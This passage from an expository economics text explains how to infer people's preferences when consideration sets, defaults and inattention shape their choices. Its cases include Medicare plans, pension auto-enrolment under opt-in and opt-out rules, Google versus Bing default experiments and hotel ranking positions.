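With that record, the researchers estimated that each extra dollar cut the odds of choosing an item by about 16 percent. An ordinary logit that treated all ten items as always visible gave only 5 percent, because expensive items appeared more often and so sold more often. The method based on asymmetry gave 15 or 18 percent, depending on how they fitted it. It also estimated fairly accurately how strongly price affected an item's chance of appearing, but its estimates of how much students liked the rarer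 items were imprecise.

This is good evidence that the method can separate taste from availability when its model of availability is right. The model was bound to be right in this experiment because the computer picked items by the same rule the method assumes, but real shoppers may overlook items in other ways.

The researchers also studied Medicare Part D, which provides prescription drug insurance to older Americans. About 94 percent of the people in their sample kept the previous year's plan. If everyone had considered every plan, that rate would imply that people disliked switching as much as losing $1,224. When the researchers allowed for inattention, they estimated that only about 15 percent of people considered any plan but their own, and the figure fell to $287.

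The symmetry argument assumes that a dollar matters equally whichever option a person picks. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) illustrate this limitation with a simple model in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*. Suppose a leftover dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to people who buy car A as to people who buy car B, perhaps because A is expensive to run. A change in A's price will then affect B's sales 1.5 times as much as the same change in B's price affects A's sales, even if every buyer considers both cars. Symmetric responses don't prove full attention either, because responses can stay symmetric however often people overlook cars for reasons unrelated to price.

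### When the options depend on taste

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that the hidden influences on attention are unrelated to those on taste. Agarwal and Somaini allow the two to be correlated and estimate a weak negative correlation, so patients who like a clinic for hidden reasons are slightly less likely to get in.

Wang's food-delivery example showed how badly such a link can mislead, but Wang also gives conditions under which analysts can correct for it if they have a record of what each person was offered. For example, suppose a referral office works in two cities and shows some patients a list containing both North and South. Whether a patient sees that list depends on which clinic the office expects her to pick from it. In the eastern city, 30 of every 100 patients see the list and choose North, and 10 see it and choose South. In the western city, the numbers are 10 and 20.

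Let *n* be the chance that the office shows the list to someone who would choose North, and *s* the chance for someone who would choose South. Dividing each count by the matching chance gives the number of people with that preference, and in each city these must add up to 100:

$$\frac{30}{n} + \frac{10}{s} = 100, \qquad \frac{10}{n} + \frac{20}{s} = 100$$

The only solution is *n* = 1/2 and *s* = 1/4. So 60 percent of patients in the east and 20 percent in the west prefer North. Counting only the choices of patients who saw the list would give 75 and 33 percent. The calculation works only if the office follows the same rule in both cities and tastes differ between them. It also requires at least as many cities as options on the list.

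### With one variable, or none

Sometimes an analyst has prices that vary for reasons unrelated to taste, but nothing that shifts what people can get or notice. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that the analyst then can't tell from the choices whether people overlooked an option or disliked it. For any population that ignores some options, they construct another that considers every option, ranks the ignored ones last, and makes the same choices at every price.

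For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. If a product's price rises by $10, people who never noticed the product lose nothing, and neither do people who noticed it but would never buy it. Bhattacharya and Martin show that demand alone is enough to calculate how much money would compensate people for the rise. For example, the share who need at most $4 is the share who would choose something else if the price rose by $4 and everyone received $4. An analyst could use this to study a new charge at North without knowing whom North refuses. But the analyst couldn't use it to predict what would happen if North began accepting everyone, because that depends on how many patients elsewhere had wanted North all along, which can't be calculated from demand alone.

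The result also requires that the price change not affect which options people have. If up to 10 percent of people lose an option when prices rise, at least 90 percent still need no more than the largest price increase in compensation. But the average loss has no upper limit, because the others may have lost an option they valued enormously.

With neither kind of variable, a system learning from the records can forecast choices as long as tastes and admissions stay the same, and it can set limits on how many patients prefer each clinic. If South accepts everyone and 30 percent of patients go to North, at least 30 percent prefer North. Repeated choices by the same people may narrow these limits, and Wang cites work by Aguiar and Kashaev (2025) that uses such choices to recover hidden choice sets and preferences together. Ribeiro (2026), in *Choice and welfare under social constraints*, finds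 that when the hidden constraint is social, a group's preferences are easier to recover if its members choose differently than if they choose alike, especially with some information about the constraint.

Clinics could also record which patients they refuse, but those records would still miss patients who never asked because they had heard that North was full.

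## Pension enrolment: who prefers the option they got by default

An American company with a pension plan will normally accept any eligible employee who asks to join. These plans, known as 401(k)s after a section of the tax code, invest a share of the employee's monthly pay for retirement. Employees can join or leave with a form or a phone call. Because both options are always available, an employee's decision ought to be good evidence of what the employee wants.

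Before April 1998, new employees at a large American health care and insurance firm joined its pension plan only if they asked to (opt-in). From then on, the firm enrolled new employees at 3 percent of salary unless they asked to leave (opt-out). Under both rules, the firm added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 percent of salary. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied the change in 2001, and Goldin and Reck later reanalysed the firm's records. In their sample, 49.1 percent of employees participated under opt-in and 85.9 percent under opt-out. The difference is 36.8 percentage points, so more than a third of employees seem to have kept whichever default the firm gave them. We can't tell from the enrolment records alone how many of those people wanted a pension.

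### Four assumptions and a formula

In Goldin and Reck's example of the internet company, 40 percent of customers let it use their data under opt-in and 65 percent under opt-out. Let *D* = 0 under opt-in and *D* = 1 under opt-out. For customer *i*, let $Y_i(0)$ and $Y_i(1)$ be what the customer would do under each policy, with 1 for giving permission and 0 for refusing, and let $Y_i^*$ be the option the customer prefers. The company observes only one of $Y_i(0)$ and $Y_i(1)$ for each customer, because each customer faces only one policy, and it never observes $Y_i^*$ directly.

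Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

1. *Frame separability.* The default doesn't change what a customer prefers, so $Y_i^*$ does not depend on *D*.
2. *Frame exogeneity.* Which policy a customer faces is unrelated to how that customer would respond to either: $(Y_i(0), Y_i(1)) \perp D_i$. Random assignment guarantees this.
3. *Consistency principle.* A customer who would do the same thing under both policies prefers that option: if $Y_i(0) = Y_i(1)$, both equal $Y_i^*$.
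4. *Frame monotonicity.* The default can only pull people towards itself: $Y_i(1) \geq Y_i(0)$. Nobody gives permission when they have to opt in but refuses when they have to opt out.

Given the fourth assumption, a customer either always gives permission, always refuses, or goes along with the default. Under opt-in, the only people who give permission are those who always would, so they make up 40 percent of customers. Under opt-out, the only people who refuse are those who always would, so they make up 35 percent. The second assumption allows us to add these figures together even though they come from different customers. In total, 75 percent are consistent choosers, and 40/75 of them, or 53 percent, prefer to give permission. If $\bar Y(0)$ and $\bar Y(1)$ are the shares giving permission under the two policies, the general formula is

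$$P(Y_i^* = 1 \mid \text{consistent}) = \frac{\bar Y(0)}{\bar Y(0) + 1 - \bar Y(1)}$$

The formula uses only people who went against the default, because they must have made a decision.

### Applying the formula to the pension plan

At the insurance firm, 49.1 percent of employees joined the plan when they had to opt in, and 14.1 percent left when they had to opt out. Consistent choosers therefore make up 63.2 percent of employees, and 77.7 percent of them (49.1/63.2) prefer to be in the plan.

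Frame exogeneity seems reasonable here. An employee's start date determined which default applied, and Madrian and Shea found that people who joined before and after the change had similar recorded characteristics. Monotonicity is impossible to check for individuals, but it would be false if participation fell under opt-out in any group. Goldin and Reck divided employees by pay, age, sex and race, and found that participation rose in every group.

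Even if a few employees always choose against the default, 77.7 percent is a minimum for the share of consistent choosers who prefer enrolment. Suppose 5 percent of employees would join only if the firm left them out. They would make up 5 percentage points of the 49.1 percent who joined under opt-in and of the 14.1 percent who left under opt-out. Removing them leaves 44.1 and 9.1 percent, so 83 percent of the true consistent choosers would prefer enrolment. The share rises because these employees add equally to both groups, which pulls the original estimate towards one half.

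The consistency principle is harder to defend. Some people might stay out under both rules because they are short-sighted about saving, and regret it later. The formula would count them as preferring to stay out. Goldin and Reck estimate that most consistent choosers under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred to stay out. They may have been short-sighted, but staying out could also have been sensible, because employees could keep the firm's contributions only after two years in the job. The estimated preference for enrolment was much higher in groups whose members tended to stay that long, and it accounted for over 90 percent of the variation between groups in who stayed. This supports the view that staying out was sensible, but it doesn't rule out short-sightedness, since short-sighted people may also change jobs more often.

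### From consistent choosers to everyone

An employer choosing a default needs to know what the other 36.8 percent prefer, because consistent choosers end up with the same option whatever the default is. The default only changes whether they have to fill in a form. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, argues that earlier approaches overlooked this by asking what the majority of all choosers prefer. In the 1990s, New Jersey made cheap car insurance with a limited right to sue the default, while Pennsylvania made full insurance the default. Drivers' preferences differ, and the default influences what some of them buy, so sales in either state can't show which default is better for those drivers.

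Without further assumptions, the share of employees at the insurance firm who prefer enrolment could be anywhere from 49.1 to 85.9 percent. The lower bound includes only those who joined under opt-in, and the upper bound adds everyone swayed by the default. Dropping monotonicity widens the range to between 35 and 100 percent. All 14.1 percent who left under opt-out could then be contrarians who would have joined under opt-in, which would leave only 35 percent who join under both rules. Nobody would refuse under both, so everyone could prefer enrolment.

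Averaging the two participation rates, which gives 67.5 percent, means assuming that exactly half of the swayed employees want to enrol. Goldin and Reck point out the same problem with a referendum that randomly gives voters one of two wordings. Voters swayed by the wording split equally, which pulls the result towards 50 percent and could defeat a proposal that needs a supermajority.

To estimate a single figure for the share of all employees who prefer enrolment, an analyst has to assume how the swayed employees' preferences relate to those of the consistent choosers. The simplest assumption is that they are the same, in which case 77.7 percent of all employees prefer enrolment. The firm's records cast doubt on this, because the consistent choosers were better paid than average and better-paid employees were keener on the plan. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points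 more likely to be consistent choosers than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher-paid group was also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment.

One correction is to apply the formula separately to each kind of employee. Suppose half of a firm's employees are well paid, and 80 percent of them participate under opt-in and 95 percent under opt-out. In the low-paid half, 20 percent participate under opt-in and 75 percent under opt-out. The formula then implies that 94 percent of well-paid consistent choosers and 44 percent of low-paid ones prefer enrolment. If swayed employees want the same as consistent choosers on similar pay, 69 percent of the whole firm prefers enrolment. Applying the formula to everyone at once would give 77 percent, because well-paid employees are more likely to be consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck applied this correction to the real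 data, using pay, age, sex and race, and estimated that 75.0 percent of employees prefer enrolment.

This correction fails if people stay with the default because they have little to gain by leaving it. Two employees of the same age and pay can have very different amounts at stake, and the one with more at stake is more likely to be a consistent chooser. Goldin and Reck therefore also fitted a model in which the benefit of enrolling follows a bell curve within each group, and people leave the default only if the benefit of leaving exceeds a fixed threshold.

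A rough version of the calculation uses one bell curve for how much employees across the whole firm benefit from enrolment. It assumes that employees act against the default only if their benefit or loss exceeds a threshold, which is the same for joining and leaving. For 49.1 percent to join and 14.1 percent to leave, the average benefit must be 0.53 standard deviations and the threshold 0.55. About 70 percent of that curve lies above zero, so about 70 percent of employees would prefer enrolment. Among the swayed employees, whose benefit or loss is too small to act on, only 57 percent would. With separate curves for each group, the published estimates are 69.2 percent of all employees and 56.1 percent of the swayed ones.

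| Assumptions | Swayed employees who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| First three only | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| All four | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| All four, and swayed employees are no keener than consistent choosers | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| All four, and swayed employees have the same preferences | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| All four, and the same preferences among similar employees | 70.9% | 75.0% |
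| All four, and people act only when enough is at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

All three point estimates imply that a clear majority prefers enrolment, but choosing between them requires evidence about why people stay with the default, which the participation rates don't provide.

### Changing attention without changing preference

An analyst can learn more about the swayed group by getting some of them to decide for themselves. Goldin and Reck propose finding a "decision quality instrument", something that affects how easily the default sways people but not what they want. Examples include a shorter form, less time pressure, and not having to memorise a ten-digit number while deciding.

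Suppose the internet company gives a randomly selected half of its customers a simpler form, with these invented results:

| | Ordinary form | Simpler form |
|---|---|---|
| Give permission under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Give permission under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |

The simpler form turns another 20 percent of customers into consistent choosers. Permission under opt-in rises by 5 points, so 5 of those 20 prefer to give it. Refusals under opt-out rise by 15 points, so the other 15 prefer to refuse. Only 25 percent of these customers want to share their data, compared with 53 percent of the original consistent choosers. If the company had assumed that swayed customers were like the rest, it would have badly overestimated how many of them want to share. The bounds on the proportion of all customers who prefer to give permission also narrow, from 40–65 percent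 to 45–50 percent.

With *Z* = 0 for the ordinary form and *Z* = 1 for the simpler one, and $\bar Y(D, Z)$ for the share giving permission under each combination, the share of newly consistent people who prefer to give permission is

$$\frac{\bar Y(0,1) - \bar Y(0,0)}{[\bar Y(1,0) - \bar Y(0,0)] - [\bar Y(1,1) - \bar Y(0,1)]}$$

The top is the 5 points, and the bottom is the 20 points by which the swayed group shrinks.

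The calculation requires that the simpler form make nobody more likely to follow the default. The form must also not change people's preferences, which analysts can sometimes check by trying it on a decision without a default. If it changes people's answers there too, it is probably affecting what they want. The form also has to be a fairly strong instrument. Goldin and Reck (2018) warn in their *Online Appendix* that when it affects only a few people, the estimate can be very imprecise and, in small samples, quite biased.

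The insurance firm's records contain no such instrument. Goldin and Reck suggest that a firm could create one by offering randomly selected employees a simpler way to choose, or financial counselling. Counselling is more doubtful because a good adviser might well change what an employee wants.

### Why people stay with a default

People may stick with a default because they take it as advice, find switching too much effort, don't notice they have a choice, or keep putting off the decision. The reason affects what we can infer about their preferences. If employees treat automatic enrolment as their employer's recommendation, the default changes which option they think is better, and frame separability fails. If switching is too much effort, the employees swayed by the default are those with little at stake, as in the bell-curve model. If some people are simply inattentive by nature, comparing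 them with similar consistent choosers makes more sense.

In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (2018), Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani tested these explanations with 949 employees of Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which set up a phone-based savings account for them. The researchers randomly assigned each employee a default contribution of 0 or 5 percent of salary and, separately, a match of 0, 25 or 50 percent on the employee's savings. Two months after the launch, employees with the 5 percent default were 40 percentage points more likely to be contributing. Offering the 50 percent match had about the same effect.

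Advice can't explain much of this, because an open lottery assigned the defaults. Employees also didn't seem to think 5 percent was the right amount, since only 6 of 472 actively chose it, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10 percent. Goldin and Reck note that employees at the American insurance firm who weren't automatically enrolled didn't move to the 3 percent default either.

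An Afghan employee could switch with very little effort, by telling the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text message. The researchers also reminded people of their default with text messages and financial surveys, but neither led to much switching. On the first payday, 22 of 943 employees changed their contribution. Inattention clearly played a part, but a small one. It may matter more for defaults that don't reduce a person's monthly pay, such as a browser's default search engine.

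A financial consultation was the only intervention that got people to switch. The part of it most closely associated with switching helped employees work out how much they would save at different contribution rates. Employees who showed present bias, or giving extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, were also more likely to stay with the default. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people put off working out what to save because it was hard. The evidence on present bias is weaker than the evidence on advice, because the researchers could assign defaults at random but could only measure people's existing present bias.

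If employees are putting off a decision, an employer can make them decide by a deadline. A large American financial services company did this, though not as an experiment. Until November 1997, it required new employees to state on a paper form, within 30 days, whether they wanted to join the pension plan. Anyone who didn't reply stayed out, but the company didn't publicise this, and only about 5 percent failed to return the form. The company then switched to telephone enrolment, and employees no longer had to state a choice.

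Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, compared employees who joined the company in the first seven months of 1997, when they had to decide whether to enrol, with those who joined in the same months of 1998, when they had to opt in. After three months, 69 percent of the 1997 group were in the plan, compared with 41 percent of the 1998 group, who took thirty months to reach 69 percent. The company made several other changes at the same time, including letting employees borrow from their accounts, but Carroll and colleagues argue that these made the plan more attractive and so would have reduced the gap. They couldn't separate the effect of having to decide from the effect of replacing paper with a phone line.

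A deadline counters both delay and inattention, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. But it does suggest a more direct way to measure preferences: if everyone has to decide and nobody has a default to fall back on, their answers might simply be what they want. The 69 percent is almost the same as the lowest point estimate for the insurance firm, but this is probably a coincidence. The financial company matched contributions more generously in 1997, and employees owned the match immediately. Participation among those who had to decide also kept rising after three months, so some people who first said no later joined.

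*Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-Out in Retirement Savings Accounts* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) used 41 million observations covering Denmark's population. It found that subsidies for retirement accounts, which work only if people take some action, mostly led people to move savings from other accounts. The 2012 working paper classed 85 percent of people as passive savers, who didn't respond to subsidies but whose saving depended heavily on automatic contributions. Active savers tended to be wealthier and to know more about finance. Similarly, consistent choosers at the American insurance firm were better paid. A system that learned only from people who make deliberate choices would therefore mainly learn what richer people want.

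### How long the effect lasts

If people are only putting off a decision, the effect of the default should fade as they get round to deciding. At the financial services company, the enrolment gap between employees who had to decide and those who had to opt in fell from 28 percentage points at three months to 17 at two years and 5 at three and a half years.

The effect of automatic enrolment can be larger and slower to fade. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2005) describes three firms where more than 85 percent of employees participated under automatic enrolment, however long they had been there. Under opt-in, 26 to 43 percent participated after six months and 57 to 69 percent after three years, so even then automatic enrolment was raising participation by at least 16 percentage points.

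These figures are also indirect evidence about the swayed employees. Between six months and three years, many people who had to opt in did so, while participation among people the firms had enrolled stayed high. If employees were gradually moving towards what they preferred, many of those the default swayed at first wanted a pension. But an employee's pay and plans can change a lot in three years, so someone who joins at 33 may have been right to stay out at 30. The people who stayed enrolled may also never have got round to leaving.

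In Afghanistan, the effect outlasted the default. After six months, the researchers ended the matches and asked every employee to decide whether to keep contributing. Overall, 45 percent chose to continue, and participation was 25 percent higher among those who had started with the 5 percent default. Two years later, those employees still had larger savings balances. Blumenstock and colleagues caution that they tested a six-month savings account rather than a pension, and that the employees were better off than most Afghans.

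### Whether there is a preference to find

All the estimates for the swayed employees rest on the assumption that these employees have a preference that is hard to discover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject that assumption. They argue that economists who try to recover people's true preferences imagine that each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose wishes are distorted by faulty psychology. In their view, psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent, and a person could reason without mistakes and still want different things in different contexts. An employee who would stay in under opt-out and stay out under opt-in hasn't necessarily made an error under either rule, and there may be no fact about whether she really prefers to be enrolled.

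Goldin and Reck acknowledge the view that inconsistent choosers have no preferences that matter for policy, citing the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Anyone who holds this view can still use the estimate for consistent choosers, 77.7 percent of whom prefer enrolment, but the estimates of 75.0 and 69.2 percent for all employees would have no clear meaning. The employer would still have to decide what to do with people who don't reply.

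Goldin defines preferences by how well each option serves a person's own objectives. An employee with no opinion about the pension plan may still want enough money to retire at 65, or expect to leave the firm within a year, and either could make one option better for her. The definition is less helpful for an employee who wants both a comfortable retirement and more money this month but has never decided how to weigh the two.

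Someone can also choose inconsistently and still have a definite preference. In their appendix, Goldin and Reck describe a model in which people don't know which option is better for them until they look into it. For example, an employee might be better off in the plan but believe that she probably wouldn't be. If the firm enrols her, she reads the details, intending to leave, and decides to stay, but if it leaves her out, she never looks. Her choices depend on the default, but when she stays in the plan, she has good reasons. In the enrolment records, she looks the same as someone who accepts either default without reading about the plan.

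The results from the financial services company also suggest that employees have stable preferences, at least on average. Those who had to decide soon after joining chose about the same contribution rates as similar employees under opt-in had reached after thirty months. If what people wanted depended entirely on how the company asked, there would be no particular reason for the two groups to reach similar rates. The groups did differ in that women contributed somewhat less than men when they had to decide straight away, but not under opt-in.

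The Afghan experiment is harder to explain with a fixed preference. After six months, every employee was asked to choose actively whether to save, with no match, and their answers still depended on which default the lottery had given them. The default may have helped savers discover a preference they already had, by letting them learn that they could manage on less pay, or it may have created the preference by making saving a habit. Either way, if an employer enrols people automatically and later asks whether they want to keep saving, more of them will say yes than if it had left them out, so it can't treat their answers as evidence of what they wanted on their first day.

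## Search engines: defaults, inattention and unfamiliar alternatives

Employees who had to decide about a pension could at least read its terms first. Someone who has used Google for fifteen years and must choose between it and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, can do little more than guess how good Bing is. Making people choose removes the effect of the default, but if they guess wrong, they may make a choice they would change after two weeks with the other engine.

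Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches and spends about $26 billion a year to be the default in browsers and on Android phones. The company says people use it because it is better and that they can easily switch to a competitor. An American court ruled in 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist. We can't tell from a log of one person's searches why she uses Google. The log would look the same if she prefers Google, wrongly thinks Bing is bad, finds the setting a nuisance to change, or has never thought about it.

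### Three ways to move people off Google

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment to separate these explanations. In March and April 2024, they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The researchers dropped people who rarely searched, had no consistent main search engine or left early, leaving 1,461 people, of whom 96 percent were Google users.

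A small control group of Google users saw instructions about bookmarks. The researchers randomly assigned the other Google users to one of three treatments:

1. *Active Choice.* The researchers asked people which engine they wanted as their default and guided them through the setting. This removes inattention and the effort of finding the setting, but people learn nothing about Bing.
2. *Switch Bonus.* The researchers offered people $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to make an active choice with no money attached. Any later difference from the Active Choice group should come from having tried Bing.
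3. *Default Change.* The researchers offered people $10 to use Bing for two days and gave them no further instructions. Anyone who wanted Google back had to remember to change the setting.

Only 1.2 percent of Google users in the Active Choice group moved to Bing, or about two of the group's 149 members. On its own, this looks like good evidence that almost all Google users prefer it.

But when the researchers offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those who switched kept using Bing after the payments ended.

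This doesn't mean that a third of all Google users would do the same, because the people who turned down the money probably liked Google more. A fairer comparison uses whole groups, including the people who refused. The table shows Bing's share of searches among Google users in each group, with the three payment levels pooled.

| Group | During the paid period | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
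| Control | – | 1% |
| Active Choice | – | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | 60% | 22% |
| Default Change | 73% | 40% |

The Default Change group had to use Bing for only two days but ended up using it far more than the group that used it for two weeks and then chose. Of the people who accepted the two-day offer, 66 percent were on Bing after one week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. When the researchers asked people who had stayed with Bing why, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. Many of these people therefore had no settled preference for Bing, even though eight weeks of unpaid searches in a log would suggest one.

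### What people learned about Bing

People who were paid $10 to switch to Bing raised their rating of it relative to Google by about half a point on a five-point scale, which closed a third of the original gap. Among those who actively chose to keep Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected, 57 percent said they had got used to it, and only 5 percent said they had always meant to try it.

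For half of the $10 group, the extension also reversed the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page without their knowledge. After trying it, these users rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before. Google users had therefore expected Bing to be only slightly better than it was with its results reversed.

It is less clear that people stayed because of better links. Reversing the results lowered Bing's later share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a fall of 9 points.

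The few Bing users in the study behaved differently. When they had to choose, 14 percent switched to Google. Being paid to use Google for two weeks made no detectable difference to what they chose afterwards, presumably because they already knew what it was like. But the two groups had only 32 and 33 members, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Separating effort, inattention and mistaken beliefs

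Allcott and colleagues turn these comparisons into estimates with a model of two search engines. A share *φ* of people never reconsider their default. The others switch if they believe the alternative is better by more than the effort of switching. For people who start with Google, Bing's share is

$$s = (1-\varphi)\,S(\tilde q - c)$$

Here $\tilde q$ is how good people believe Bing is compared with Google, *c* is the effort of switching, spread over future use, and *S* converts the net advantage into the share of attentive people who pick Bing. An active choice removes *φ* and *c*, leaving $S(\tilde q)$. After two weeks with Bing, people know its actual relative quality *q*, so a second active choice gives $S(q)$. The shape of *S* can be estimated by comparing how many people switch at different payments, since each payment makes Bing more attractive by a known amount.

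The Default Change group provides the estimate of inattention. A rough version of the calculation starts with the 73 percent of searches that went to Bing during the paid days. Inattentive people stay where they are. The rest eventually choose, and if they come to value Bing as much as the Switch Bonus group did, 22 percent of them will keep it. The final share of 40 percent then implies

$$0.40 = 0.73\varphi + 0.22(1-\varphi)$$

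so *φ* is about 35 percent. The full model gives 34 percent, with a confidence interval from 20 to 41 percent. The researchers call these people permanently inattentive, but they followed them for only two months, and some might have noticed later.

Few people switched when the researchers made them choose, because most inattentive Google users already had the engine they would have picked. In the model, only 2.7 percent of Chrome users would choose Bing without trying it, so making the inattentive third of users choose adds less than one percentage point to Bing's share.

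The estimated cost of switching is less than half a cent per fortnight. If effort had been keeping many people from Bing, guiding them through the setting should have led more of them to switch. The exit survey is slightly at odds with this, since some people said that changing back was too much effort, but the published figure combines them with those who forgot.

The effect of mistaken beliefs is also small in money terms. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would need $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and $2.99 afterwards. A difference of 21 cents can still change many choices because many people are nearly indifferent. Offering $1 raised Bing's share to 31 percent, but about a quarter of searches still went to other engines when the researchers offered $25.

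The model assumes that everyone who hasn't tried Bing underestimates it by the same amount. The experiment couldn't detect whether some of the people who refused $10 would have been pleasantly surprised.

### Simulating choice screens and new defaults

The researchers used the model to predict the effects of different policies, after adjusting the mix of browsers to match American desktop use. Google is the default search engine in Chrome, and Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge. Consumer surplus is the dollar value people get from the engine they use, so it falls when they end up with one they like less.

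| Scenario | Google's share | Change in surplus per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone chooses actively | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows both engines' quality | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Everyone knows both and chooses actively | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Choice screen on Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen on Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

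If everyone had to choose, Google's share would rise slightly, because more Edge users would move to Google than Chrome users would move to Bing. Almost all of the $5.47 gain comes from Edge users, some of whom strongly prefer Google and have never switched. The study included very few Edge users, which makes this figure less certain.

Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share sharply, but it would leave inattentive people on Bing even if they strongly preferred Google. The resulting loss to users depends on how much the keenest Google users value Google. The experiment didn't measure values above $25 a fortnight, so the researchers capped individual preferences at that amount. Raising the cap to $50 increases the estimated loss from about $73 to $110 per person per year.

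A delayed choice screen would let people try Bing and then require them to choose a search engine. The predicted effect on surplus is close to zero, partly because the researchers assume that people go through this only once every six years, when they replace their computers. If browsers reset more often, the two weeks on a less preferred engine would take up a larger share of people's time, and the small gain could become a small loss.

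### Choosing before and after trying

Among Chrome users in these simulations, Bing's share is 1.3 percent under the current default and 2.7 percent when people have to choose. It rises to 18 percent when they also know what Bing is like. Removing the default shows which search engine people currently think they prefer, which may differ from the one they would prefer after trying the alternative. An analyst with data only from a choice screen would see a deliberate choice from every user but couldn't tell which choices would change. Looking for people who choose consistently doesn't help either, because someone can choose Google under every default and still be wrong about Bing.

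These mistakes change many choices, but correcting everyone's beliefs would be worth only 32 cents per person per year, since most of the people who would switch are close to indifferent. Market share is a poor measure of how badly an observer has misjudged people's preferences, because a few Edge users who strongly prefer Google may lose more than a much larger number of Chrome users who would slightly prefer Bing.

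As with the Afghan savings accounts, it isn't clear whether people discovered a preference or acquired one. Someone who stays because Bing is better than she expected has corrected a mistake, but someone who stays because she has got used to it may have preferred Google before and Bing afterwards, without being wrong either time. When Allcott and colleagues tried versions of the model in which use creates a habit, the predicted market shares hardly changed and the effects on surplus changed modestly. The distinction therefore matters little for predicting what people will do, but it matters for deciding which of their two choices to respect. One possible test would be to return people to Google for two weeks and then ask them to choose again. Those who had learned something lasting about Bing should still choose it, whereas a habit might fade.

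### The participants and the researchers' ties

The participants were younger, better educated, better paid and more often white than American adults overall. They also took surveys for money, and 66 percent of the Bing users said they used Bing partly for its rewards, which people can redeem for Microsoft products. Such people may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. The researchers reweighted the sample by age, income and education and reached similar conclusions, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured. They also couldn't run parts of the experiment on phones, where switching may be harder.

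Three of the five researchers, Allcott, Castillo and Musolff, previously worked at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has consulted for Google on litigation and belonged to a research network funded by Microsoft. Microsoft also gave the team Bing's search logs, which they used to study whether more data improves search results. The researchers say in their ProMarket summary that Microsoft had no right to review the paper.

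### Choice screens on phones

In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) compared search on phones across countries before and after regulators intervened. They estimate that Google lost less than one percentage point of market share in the European Economic Area, but over 10 points in Russia and Turkey.

The European result fits the small effect of Active Choice, but the choice screen also reached few people. The 2023 draft of *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* explains that Europeans saw it only when they set up a new Android device, and estimates that showing it on every Android device would have lowered Google's share by about 3 points. That may be too high, since the draft also estimated the actual European effect at up to 2 points, and the published estimate of that effect is lower.

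In Russia, all Android users could choose between Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. Turkey had no choice screen, but its competition authority made Google change its contracts so that phone makers could negotiate a different default. The draft finds that search engines people already knew gained more from choice screens. We would expect this if unfamiliarity keeps people from choosing alternatives, although the policies also differed in how many people they reached.

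Earlier tests by DuckDuckGo, a competitor of Google, suggested a much larger effect. According to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020), the company tested menus with 12,000 people and concluded that the menus could reduce Google's mobile share by 20 percent in the United States, 22 percent in Britain and 16 percent in Australia. DuckDuckGo had an interest in the result, and choosing from a menu in a test is different from choosing an engine for one's own phone.

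An experiment on iPhones may give better evidence. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, September 2025) describes fifteen conditions, six on desktop computers and nine on iPhones. The researchers were still collecting data when they wrote it, and it gives no results. Allcott and colleagues had to guide people through changing the search engine setting by hand, but on iPhones a small program can change it automatically. The researchers also ask people to rate search engines in both phases of the study, so they can check whether opinions change with experience.

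Some participants choose from a list of five engines, others choose from a list without Google, and others have DuckDuckGo set for them. Another group receives information about DuckDuckGo and encouragement to try it, which could show whether reading about an alternative has the same effect as using it. The sample may miss some of Google's keenest users, because iPhone participants must mainly use Google in Safari and must not have the Google app installed during the study, according to the consent form for Princeton University's *Search Engine Engagement Study*.

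One iPhone condition also puts Google last on the list. In DuckDuckGo's tests, moving Google to the last screen of the menu made no statistically significant difference to how often people selected it, and most people scrolled through the options before choosing. But a list of five familiar names is easy to read to the end, and people may be less thorough with hundreds of options.

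## Hotel and search listings: separating liking from position on the page

A search for hotels in a big city can return several pages of results, and many people look only at the first. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) reports that about two thirds of searches for Manhattan hotels on one travel site didn't go past the first page. Hotels near the top of a list get more clicks both because more people see them and because travel sites try to list the most appealing hotels first, and a log of clicks mixes these two effects.

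### Hotels in random order

An Expedia experiment lets researchers separate how much people like a hotel from the effect of its position on the page. Between November 2012 and June 2013, Expedia showed some people its usual list, with the hotels they were most likely to want at the top, and others a list in random order. Ursu analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third of them with the random order. The first page listed 27 hotels on average.

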